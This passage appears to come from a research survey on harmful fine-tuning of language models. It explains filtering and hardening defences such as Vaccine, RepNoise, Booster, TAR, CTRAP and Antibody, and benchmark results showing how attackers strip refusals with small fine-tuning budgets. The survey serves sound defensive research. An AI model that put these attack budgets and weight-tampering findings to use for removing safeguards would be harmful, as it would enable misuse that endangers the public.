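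O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the bottleneck would be data, not computing. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. Maiwald and colleagues accept that their $50 figure applies only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The argument is weaker for protein models, because anyone can get the missing sequences from public databases.

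How much text an attacker needs is also uncertain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model made up for the removal of medical text after training on 100,000 tokens, thousands of times fewer than the Deep Ignorance models withstood.

| Source | Parameters | Subject filtered out | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Answering exam questions | Resisted up to 305 million |
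| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Predicting Wikipedia text | 85 to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical papers | 0.1 million |

The tests probably explain part of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which takes much less training text than learning the facts for an exam. But the models, subjects and filters differ too, so none of these numbers is a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter.

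Glarou and Jaggi also tried to increase the number of tokens needed for recovery. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01 percent of the pretraining total.

An attacker who has the weights can also alter them before fine-tuning to make relearning easier. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some weights of a filtered Deep Ignorance model, without changing its answers, raised its accuracy after a short tuning attack by 8.7 percentage points. Resistance to tuning therefore depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on what information the model contains.

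Filtering makes attacks through a tuning service easier to detect, because a customer has to upload a large amount of virology material to teach a filtered model virology. A closed vendor or a host can look for that material before running the job. The ten obedience examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, contained nothing for a screening tool to find. Screening can't catch someone who downloads the weights, because they can train the model without showing the data to anyone.

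## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning

Filtering does little for the telephone company, because its 20 bad dialogues would mostly weaken the chatbot's refusals. Hardening is meant to make those refusals last, usually by adding a term to the safety training objective. Later harmful fine-tuning should then either make little progress or damage the model.

Researchers track an attack's progress with two losses. Harmful loss, $L_h$, is the model's average prediction loss on answers that fulfill harmful requests. Capability loss, $L_c$, is the same average on tasks that measure general ability. Both use the negative log probability from the formula for supervised fine-tuning, so a low value means the model assigns those answers high probability. A good safety-trained model has a high harmful loss and a low capability loss. An attacker wants both to be low, because a model that complies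 with requests for malware but can no longer write working code is of little use.

A defender can try to stop the attacker from lowering harmful loss or from keeping the model capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen hardening methods into two strategies on this basis. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to keep harmful loss high while an attacker trains to lower it. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful loss fall but makes capability loss rise with it.

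The fifteen methods also reduce to four templates for the training objective, which differ in how they represent an attacker who hasn't arrived yet. Each template adds something to an ordinary alignment loss:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_s$ for its loss on refusals of harmful prompts. The capability term keeps the model useful. The published versions of Vaccine and Booster, two of the best-known methods, train only on refusals at this stage, so a commercial developer would have to add that term.

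### Refusing under disturbance

The first template is to train the model to keep refusing while something disturbs it. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, got this idea from studying activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They recorded a model's activations on the examples that had taught it to refuse, both before and after fine-tuning. The activations moved further when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. They suspect the refusal fails because the shifted activations no longer carry the right information about the request.

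Vaccine shifts the activations on purpose during safety training, in the most damaging direction it can find, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\ L_s(\theta;\ \epsilon)$$

The disturbance $\epsilon$ has a part for every layer, and $\rho$ limits its total size. Each training step works like this:

1. Run the model on a batch of safety examples and calculate, for every layer, which change in its output would raise the loss fastest.
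2. Scale these changes so that their combined size is $\rho$.
3. Run the same batch again with the changes added to each layer's output.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss from this second run.

Vaccine's disturbance in the worst direction works better than random noise. In one comparison, the fine-tuned model was 93.6 percent accurate at classifying film reviews with Vaccine but only 73.8 percent accurate with random noise, which also protected it less well. Larger disturbances protect refusals better but reduce accuracy more.

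The second run roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama 2 7B. Huang, Hu and Liu measured only about 0.1 gigabytes of extra memory, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes the memory overhead as significant because the method must store activations, gradients and disturbances for all layers. The targeted method reduces this overhead by disturbing only some of the layers.

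Zloczower and colleagues compare the result to a basin in which the model can move a short way in any direction and still refuse. The objective doesn't cover longer moves. Other methods in this template disturb the weights instead of the activations. One method, LoX, requires no further training. It compares the weights before and after safety training, finds the main directions in which they changed, and moves the weights further in those directions.

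### Turning harmful text into noise

A developer could also try to make the model worse at producing harmful answers by training it to increase its loss on them (gradient ascent). Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) found in *Representation Noising* that this mostly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still represent harmful text in an orderly way, so an attacker can quickly restore the harmful answers.

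Their method, RepNoise, is the main example of the second template, which removes harmful information from inside the model. Its objective has three terms:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_h$$

The first term keeps the model good at harmless tasks. The last term is subtracted, so training raises the loss on harmful text. The middle term compares the model's activations on harmful text, layer by layer, with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and shrinks as the two become more alike. If the activations were random, they would carry no information about the text, and later layers couldn't recover what earlier ones had lost. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to removing the information that an attacker would build on.

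The defense depends on hardening the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first ten layers during hardening, an attack with 10,000 harmful examples raised the model's harmfulness score to 0.73, about the same as with no defense. When they hardened every layer, the score after the same attack was 0.12.

RepNoise needs both a safe and a harmful answer to each prompt, which makes its data more expensive to collect than Vaccine's. RepNoise also removes only the structure it can find in those examples, and an attacker may use a different kind of harmful text, a weakness Rosati and colleagues acknowledge.

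### Simulating the attacker

The third template trains against a simulated attack. At each step, the developer works out what the weights would become if somebody fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, then adds a penalty that depends on how that altered model behaves:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{weights after the simulated attack}$$

In the simplest version, the attack lasts one step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, penalize the amount by which that step lowers harmful loss:

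$$\min_{\theta}\ L_s(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert}$$

The gradient $\nabla L_h$ points in the direction in which harmful loss rises fastest, so the attacker steps in the opposite direction. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every simulated step the same size, $\alpha$.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's harmful loss is 2.0, meaning it typically gives each token of a harmful answer a probability of about 14 percent. One simulated step lowers the loss to 1.4, or about 25 percent per token. The loss has fallen by 0.6, so the penalty is $0.6\lambda$, or 3.0 at Booster's default setting of $\lambda = 5$. After hardening, the same step lowers the loss only from 2.0 to 1.9. The penalty is now $0.1\lambda$, or 0.5, and the attacker gains a sixth as much from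 the step.

For a small step, the loss falls by roughly $\alpha$ times the length of the gradient. Booster's default $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the gradient in this example has shrunk from a length of about 6 to about 1. Booster therefore flattens the harmful loss around the model's weights, which slows an attacker.

Booster penalizes the fall in harmful loss rather than its level. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Booster's models started with a lower harmful loss than ordinary safety-trained models. During fine-tuning, their loss fell slowly, while the ordinary models' loss fell quickly and ended up lower.

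An exact calculation of the penalty's effect on the weights would need second derivatives, which are very expensive for a large model. Booster leaves them out and updates the weights with three gradients, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big[\nabla L_s(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(\nabla L_h(\theta) - \nabla L_h(\theta')\big)\big]$$

Each of the three gradients takes one forward and backward pass. The first pass uses safety examples, the second uses harmful examples, and the third uses the same harmful examples after the simulated step. About 50 harmful examples were enough in the tests, but 20 were not. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 72 percent of harmful prompts, a higher rate than with no hardening.

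A real attacker takes more than one step. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate attacks of 64 steps in a method called TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". It works like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or the removal of a dangerous subject.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps.
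3. Measure how well the safeguard has survived the attack.
4. Update the original weights so that it would have survived better.
5. In the same update, keep the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.
6. Repeat with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds when protecting against dangerous knowledge or 100 when protecting refusals.

TAR saves a great deal of computation by treating the whole 64-step attack as a fixed change added to the starting weights, instead of calculating how each step depends on those weights.

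The measure used in the third step makes a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to make the loss explode during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually blocked progress throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a loss that favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

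### Making harmful tuning ruin the model

A defender can also use a simulated attack to make a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. *CTRAP* (2025) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, as Booster does, but then trains the altered model to answer ordinary conversation with a repeated token such as "error". The published model still answers normally because this training applies only to the weights after the harmful step. An attacker who moves the weights in that direction should get a model that no longer works.

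The fourth template creates the same kind of trap without simulating an attack. It adds a term that ties progress on harmful examples to damage elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

In SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), this term compares the gradient of harmful loss with the gradient of capability loss and trains them to point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful gradient, capability loss changes by approximately

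$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_h$$

When the two gradients oppose each other, their product is negative and capability loss rises. The damage from a few steps may be too small to stop an attacker, so SEAM also raises harmful loss at the start. The attacker then needs more steps to succeed, and each step should do more damage.

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) changes only the training data. The developer pairs harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. An SDD model asked how to read an ex-partner's messages might explain how to prune roses. *SDD* (2025) argues that fine-tuning such a model toward harmful answers damages its general ability, while users with harmless intentions notice no difference. The method uses ordinary supervised training and needs no harmful answers. But a user who asks something harmful may get a baffling reply instead of a clear refusal.

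If the telephone company's 20 bad dialogues triggered self-destruction, it would receive a chatbot that had become worse at answering billing questions, and would probably complain to the company that sold it the fine-tuning. It would at least know that something was wrong, whereas ordinary harmful fine-tuning barely affects accuracy on the customer's task. However, the other 980 dialogues might prevent the collapse, since they train the model to answer normal questions well. CTRAP's harmless test tasks were classifying film reviews, sorting news articles and solving school math problems, which don't much resemble help-desk conversations.

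### What the methods need and what they cost

All seven methods must be applied before customers or attackers can train the model. They differ in the data they need and in how much they add to each training step.

| Method | Strategy | Examples needed | Work beyond ordinary safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Refusals of harmful prompts | One more pass per step |
| RepNoise | Anchoring | Safe and harmful answers to the same prompts | Comparing activations with noise in every layer |
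| Booster | Anchoring | Refusals and at least some dozens of harmful answers | Two more passes per step |
| TAR | Anchoring | Harmful examples and harmless text | Simulated attacks of 64 steps |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Refusals, harmful answers and ordinary conversation | One simulated harmful step per training step |
| SEAM | Self-destruction | Refusals, harmful answers and ordinary tasks | Comparing harmful and harmless gradients |
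| SDD | Self-destruction | Harmful prompts with good but unrelated answers | None |

Huang and colleagues measured the training time and peak memory of three of these methods on Llama 2 7B with LoRA. Ordinary safety training took 0.54 hours and 49 gigabytes, Vaccine took 1.06 hours and 51 gigabytes, Booster took 1.86 hours and 58 gigabytes, and RepNoise took 2.69 hours and 72 gigabytes. A customer's fine-tuning job took 0.10 hours in every case. Booster's extra 1.3 hours over ordinary safety training is therefore about as long as 13 such jobs, but is needed only once per base model. TAR is much more demanding. Its 750 rounds come to 48,000 simulated training steps if each round uses one full attack.

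Hardening can also make the model less capable. Rosati and colleagues distinguish stability, which requires a hardened model to be as good as the original before any fine-tuning, from trainability, which requires that customers can still tune it for harmless tasks. RepNoise did well on both. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46 to 45 percent, and the hardened model learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original.

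TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect refusals, the model's MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. After Zloczower and colleagues hardened the Zephyr model with CTRAP, it answered 57 percent of their general test questions correctly before any attack, compared with 66 percent for the original. A vendor would find it hard to sell a model with losses that large.

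Booster does not appear to reduce accuracy. After fine-tuning on harmless film-review data, models hardened with it reached 92.9 percent accuracy, while models with ordinary safety training reached 81.5 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary models had learned refusals so thoroughly that they refused harmless questions too. A commercial developer would also train on ordinary tasks to prevent this, so the comparison slightly overstates Booster's advantage. The test measured accuracy only on the customer's task, which can stay high while other abilities decline.

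Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights and supervised training on refusals. Commercial developers often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Huang, Hu and Liu think Vaccine could work with it, but they list the reliance on supervised training as a limitation. A closed vendor controls every stage of training, but to harden its largest model it would still have to adapt the method and pay for the experiments.

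### What a host could do with downloaded weights

None of these methods requires the original training run. Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already safety-trained, and Tamirisa and colleagues started from the finished Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zloczower and colleagues hardened four downloaded chat models with six methods, including Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and SDD.

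A host that followed the same procedures would need substitutes for the developer's training examples of refusals and ordinary skills. Zloczower and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write refusals and used Alpaca for ordinary instructions. Such substitutes can protect only the abilities they exercise. A model that reads legal contracts well might lose some of that skill during hardening if the substitute data contained no contracts, and the host might not think to test for the loss.

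Licenses are another obstacle for a host that sells fine-tuning, because BeaverTails, the source of harmful examples for much of this research, and Alpaca both prohibit commercial use. The host would need permission or would have to write, generate or buy its own examples. The code for Vaccine, Booster and SDD is licensed for commercial use, but Zloczower and colleagues found no license file in the public code for CTRAP.

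LoX would spare a host most of this trouble, since it involves no training. But the host would need the weights from before safety training as well as the finished ones. Meta published both for Llama 2, but if a developer releases only the finished model, no one else can apply LoX to it.

Hosts, like closed vendors, have the advantage that they can control the fine-tuning settings. Every template prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who takes 64 steps or who moves the activations no further than $\rho$. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing enforces these limits after release, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose the learning rate and train for as long as they like. A company that runs the fine-tuning job can cap the learning rate and the number of epochs, which makes the tuned copy more likely to stay near the weights that the hardening protects,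 but customers would lose control of those settings.

### Antibody, before and during the job

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine hardening with a change to the customer's fine-tuning job. Before the job, their method trains the model with this objective:

$$L_s(\theta) + \lambda_t\,\big[L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta')\big] + \lambda_r L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta')$$

The middle term is Booster's penalty, except that Booster keeps the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, fixed, while Antibody recalculates $\lambda_t$ at every step and sets it to zero when ordinary safety training is already flattening the harmful loss fast enough. The last term trains the model to keep giving a generic refusal after the simulated harmful step, whereas CTRAP trains the model to break down after such a step.

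During the customer's job, Antibody gives less weight to examples that look harmful. For each prompt $x$ in the customer's file, it compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer $y$ and how likely it is to give a generic refusal $y_r$:

$$r = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)}$$

Antibody then turns the scores in each batch into weights that add up to one. Suppose a batch contains two of the telephone company's dialogues. The one about a broken router has a score of 2, and the one about reading an ex-partner's messages has a score of −2, because the model is more likely to refuse than to answer. With these invented scores, the router dialogue gets 98 percent of the weight and the other gets 2 percent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would weight them equally. Antibody recalculates the scores throughout fine-tuning, which adds computation to every customer's job.

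Antibody's hardening takes place before the fine-tuning job, so it requires control of at least the last step of the model's training. Its weighting of training examples requires only control of the job. A host could use the weighting on an ordinary Llama model, because normal safety training also makes refusals likely after harmful prompts. The weighting would work less well if the model began to lose its refusals during the job, since harmful examples would then gain weight. The refusal term in the hardening objective addresses this problem.

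Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a Llama 2 model, which they tuned on school math problems mixed with 20 percent harmful examples. Without any of the parts, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 23.9 percent of harmful prompts. Flattening the harmful loss reduced this to 13.0 percent, then weighting the customer's examples reduced it to 4.4 percent, and adding the refusal term reduced it to 1.2 percent. Because they tested the weighting only after flattening the loss, the experiment doesn't show how much a host would gain from weighting alone. The drop from 4.4 to 1.2 percent does suggest that hardening can add to what a host could do for itself, since both of those models used the weighting.

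## How well hardened models resist fine-tuning

Most of the evidence for hardening so far comes from the people who invented the methods, and a real attacker may not use the attacks they chose to test. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR more thoroughly than most, using up to 26 simulated attacks that varied in data, learning rate and number of steps. TAR withstood a wide range of these attacks, most of which defeated the ordinary safeguards. But its resistance was uneven against methods like LoRA and against some learning rates that differed from those used in its training.

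Casper and colleagues write that the best methods have resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them, far fewer than their inventors often report. Methods that lasted longer tended to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Scoring harm and ability

Many early tests counted any answer that didn't refuse as harmful, even if it was vague or incoherent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a score that also measures how useful the answer would be to somebody with bad intentions. A second language model acts as judge. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, which the formula rescales to run from 0 to 1:

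$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The StrongREJECT judge gives a score of 0 to a refusal or to a promise to help that contains nothing useful. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.58 for a search for refusal phrases.

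Scores depend on the judge, which matters when comparing studies. For the same attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues got an average score of 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.76 with a small model that Souly and colleagues had trained as a judge.

Testers also measure a model's ability after an attack, since an attacker needs a model that still works. TamperBench uses *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with more reasoning questions and ten answer options instead of four, so guessing scores about 10 percent. MMLU-Pro doesn't test everything a model does, but in TamperBench, attacks that lowered its score by at least 10 percent usually also lowered scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions by at least 10 percent.

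### Forty tries per attack

TamperBench tests 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples in different ways, two fine-tune it on harmless text from books, and one disturbs the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each model, Hossain and colleagues automatically searched 40 combinations of settings, with up to 1,024 training steps. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10 percent of its original value, so a model that started at 45 percent could fall no lower than 40.5 percent. Without this limit, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59 percent to 18 percent.

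Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Training on the book text did less damage, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct still averaged 0.35 afterward. Because the search was for the most harmful settings, 0.35 is closer to the worst result a customer could get by accident than to a typical one.

Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the methods' inventors. After malicious tampering, four of them refused only 9 to 13 percent of harmful requests, about the same as the ordinary model's 10 percent. One of the four was made with CRL, a method that groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together. It did somewhat better after training on book text, with an average score of 0.26 instead of 0.35.

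TAR, the fifth, still refused 38 percent of harmful requests after malicious tampering, and its worst-case score was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. But before any attack, it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary model scored about 45. Some of the loss occurred because TAR often wrote out an answer where the test required a letter. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers more leniently, TAR's score rose to 24 percent. A developer would still lose about half of the model's score on this test for a modest gain in resistance.

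Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves to three models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the version of Llama-3-8B without Meta's safety training. On both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unhardened model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites the training data, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent, no better than guessing. The attacks still raised these models' average harm scores to at least 0.70.

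These tests may be unfair to the defenses because they used default settings from the original papers, often on models those settings were not meant for. On the older Llama-2-7B, Hossain and colleagues' version of Booster did work, cutting the score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. The damage from CTRL may also have little to do with the method, because ordinary training on the same mix of data did just as much damage. But when the team later searched for better settings for Booster and a simplified version of TAR, a full-strength LoRA attack still brought every model's score to at least 0.82.

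### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tried a simpler kind of escalation, in which the data and objective never changed. They applied six hardening methods to four models, and for most of the methods they chose settings that balanced safety and ability. Then they fine-tuned each hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and measured it at 21 points along the way. They did this at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in all, and attacked the original models the same way for comparison.

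The hardened model was more harmful after fine-tuning than before in all 72 runs. Its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs the score rose during the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as the unhardened model's. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unhardened one at 0.528.

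The attack sometimes improved the model's general ability. Llama 2 hardened with Vaccine scored 45 percent on a set of general questions before the attack. At the highest learning rate, the attack raised that score to 54 percent and increased harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393.

The main exception was VAA, a relative of Vaccine that puts extra emphasis on the safety examples a model is most likely to lose. With VAA, Zephyr's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the hardening had already lowered Zephyr's ability from 66 to 43 percent, and the attack at the highest learning rate lowered it further, to 38. On Qwen3-8B, VAA behaved more like a self-destruct mechanism. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while ability dropped from 46 to 26 percent, roughly the level of guessing.

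CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, but on Zephyr the damage was only partial and didn't stop the attack. At the highest learning rate, ability fell from 57 to 50 percent as harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The attacker gets a somewhat less capable model that complies with most of the requests it complied with before the defense.

Each run used one random seed, and all the harmful examples came from one dataset. The attacks also lasted only three epochs, so Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would have survived a longer one. These limits make the exceptions less certain but do little to weaken the main finding, since a more determined attacker would presumably do at least as well.

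*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that methods other than fine-tuning also remove refusals from some models hardened with TAR or SEAM, so an attacker who has the weights may not need to fine-tune.

### Who sets the training budget

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to publish a model that nobody can fine-tune for harmful uses, but they apply less directly to a fine-tuning service. An attacker who downloads the weights sets the whole training budget, including the number of steps, the learning rate and the share of harmful data, after the developer has committed to a defense. On a service, the provider can set the number of steps and the learning rate, but it has less control over the share of harmful data because it can remove only the harmful examples it finds.

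In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Antibody, tested hardening in both situations. Their method, BECON, flattens the harmful loss around the model's weights, as Booster does, and also changes the curvature of that loss so that an attacker's steps should make less progress. In the service test, they tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples that mixed school math problems with harmful questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the tuned model answered harmfully.

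| Protection | No harmful examples | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.1 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| BECON | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Lisa (applied during the job) | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.2 |

The telephone company's file is 2 percent harmful, so it would fall between the first two columns. In that range, Booster and BECON kept harmful answers to about 2 percent, while with ordinary safety training they rose to almost 11 percent. Vaccine helped a little at low shares of harmful data and not at all at high ones.

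Lisa is a tuning-stage defense, so a host could use it on a model that nobody had hardened. It did better than Booster at the two highest shares and nearly as well as BECON. However, models tuned with Lisa solved only 9 percent of the math problems on average, compared with 16 percent for both Booster and BECON. The test doesn't show how Lisa performs on a hardened model.

In the open-weight test, the attacker trained on harmful examples alone. The BECON model gave harmful answers to 1 percent of harmful prompts after five epochs, 27 percent after 20, and 53 percent after 100. RepNoise went from 13 to 56 percent over the same range, and TAR was already at 43 percent after five epochs. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. This fits how the method works, since an attacker who makes less progress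 with each step can take more or larger steps.

Hardening that only delays fine-tuning does little to stop someone who can train for many hours, but it may be very useful to a company that stops every fine-tuning job after a few epochs.

### When limits on the job are not enough

Hardening can fail even when the fine-tuning job is short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes tests on a job much like one a customer might order, with 800 math problems and 200 harmful examples, except that it changed all the model's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter. The job ran for 2,000 steps of four examples each, or eight passes through the file. Afterward, a model with ordinary safety training gave fully harmful answers to 56 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a public test set. Hardening with Booster made almost no difference (57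 percent), while models hardened with Vaccine (73 percent) and TAR (91 percent) did clearly worse than the unhardened model.

The same work introduces PATCHER, which simulates a 300-step attack and saves computation by reusing the resulting weight change for many rounds of defensive training. PATCHER lowered the figure to 18 percent. But its protection weakened when the customer's file was larger, and it depended on where the harmful examples came from. With examples from the Toxic-DPO dataset, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers 71 percent of the time, against 76 percent for ordinary safety training. The main tests used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

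The source of the harmful examples could matter a great deal for a real service, because a developer hardens a model against the harmful data it has and customers bring their own. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested Vaccine and Booster on harmful data similar to the data used to build them. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports that hardening did poorly on a Llama 3 8B model when the harmful data used for hardening and for fine-tuning came from different sources, though it makes this comparison to support a rival defense. The telephone company's transcripts, in which an employee walks a caller through an ex-partner's voicemail settings, don't look much like the blunt questions and answers in BeaverTails.

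### A hardened model under a service's limits

A weakened attack in TamperBench comes closest to testing hardening combined with a host's limits. Hossain and colleagues restricted LoRA tuning to at most 64 steps and made 2 percent of the data harmful. With batches of 16 examples, 64 steps cover 1,024 examples, almost exactly one pass through the telephone company's file, and about 20 of those examples are harmful.

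The team first searched for the most damaging attack within these limits, then for the defense settings that best resisted it, and finally let the attacker search again. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the version of Llama-3-8B without Meta's safety training, Booster cut it only from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified version of TAR, which simulates a single attack step, cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

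A score of 0.56 after such a short job with so little harmful data suggests that a company can't rely on limits alone. The Qwen3-8B result shows that hardening can sometimes close most of the gap, even against an attacker who adapts to the defense. This is probably the best evidence so far that a service would benefit from starting with a hardened model, no matter who hardened it.

The Llama result is a reason not to count on Booster. Meta had given that model no safety training, so Booster had to teach it to refuse as well as make the refusals last, which might explain the difference. The method might also just suit some models better than others. A vendor would want to know which explanation is right before selling fine-tuning that relies on Booster for protection.

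The test also left out most of the precautions a careful host would take, such as screening the examples, adding refusals to the file and repairing the model afterward. Any of these might have lowered the 0.56 without hardening. The defender also knew what kind of attack to prepare for. The limits are tight for a paying customer, since three epochs on the telephone company's file would take about 190 steps at the same batch size. Hossain and colleagues tested nothing between the short job in this test and the full-strength attack, which defeated the same hardened models, so their results don't show how much tuning a service could allow before the protection failed.

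Hardening with Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score, by 14 percentage points with the default settings and by 8 with the better ones. Every customer would get the weaker model, including those whose fine-tuning files contain nothing harmful.

### From small models to large ones

All the hardened models in these tests had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and commercial models are often much larger. Ordinary safety training also seems to be weak in larger models. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger, unhardened models using 64 harmful examples and 30 combinations of settings. Qwen3-32B reached a score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

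The smallest models in TamperBench scored lower for harmfulness after tampering, which doesn't necessarily mean they resisted it better. When Hossain and colleagues compared the Qwen3 versions without safety training, the smallest refused about as rarely as the 8-billion-parameter one, but its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. A larger model that loses its refusals is therefore likely to be more dangerous, even if it loses them no faster.

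It is much less clear whether hardening works as well on a large model. Extra capacity might let a model keep its refusals without losing other abilities, or it might help the model relearn harmful behavior from fewer examples. Booster's results differ widely between two models of about the same size, so neither result is a good guide to a model ten or a hundred times larger. To find out, a developer would have to harden the large model and then attack it with the budget its customers would have.

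## Testing an open model's worst case before release

A closed vendor can retest its model whenever someone invents a better attack, and can change the model or restrict customers' fine-tuning jobs if the attack works. An open-weight developer has to test before release because it can't recall the weights afterward. It needs to know how dangerous the model could become if someone with plenty of time and money fine-tuned it for harm without a provider's restrictions.

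Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, while an attacker will use a modified one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it for harmful uses and measured what the resulting models could do.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

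OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues tested the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, on biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

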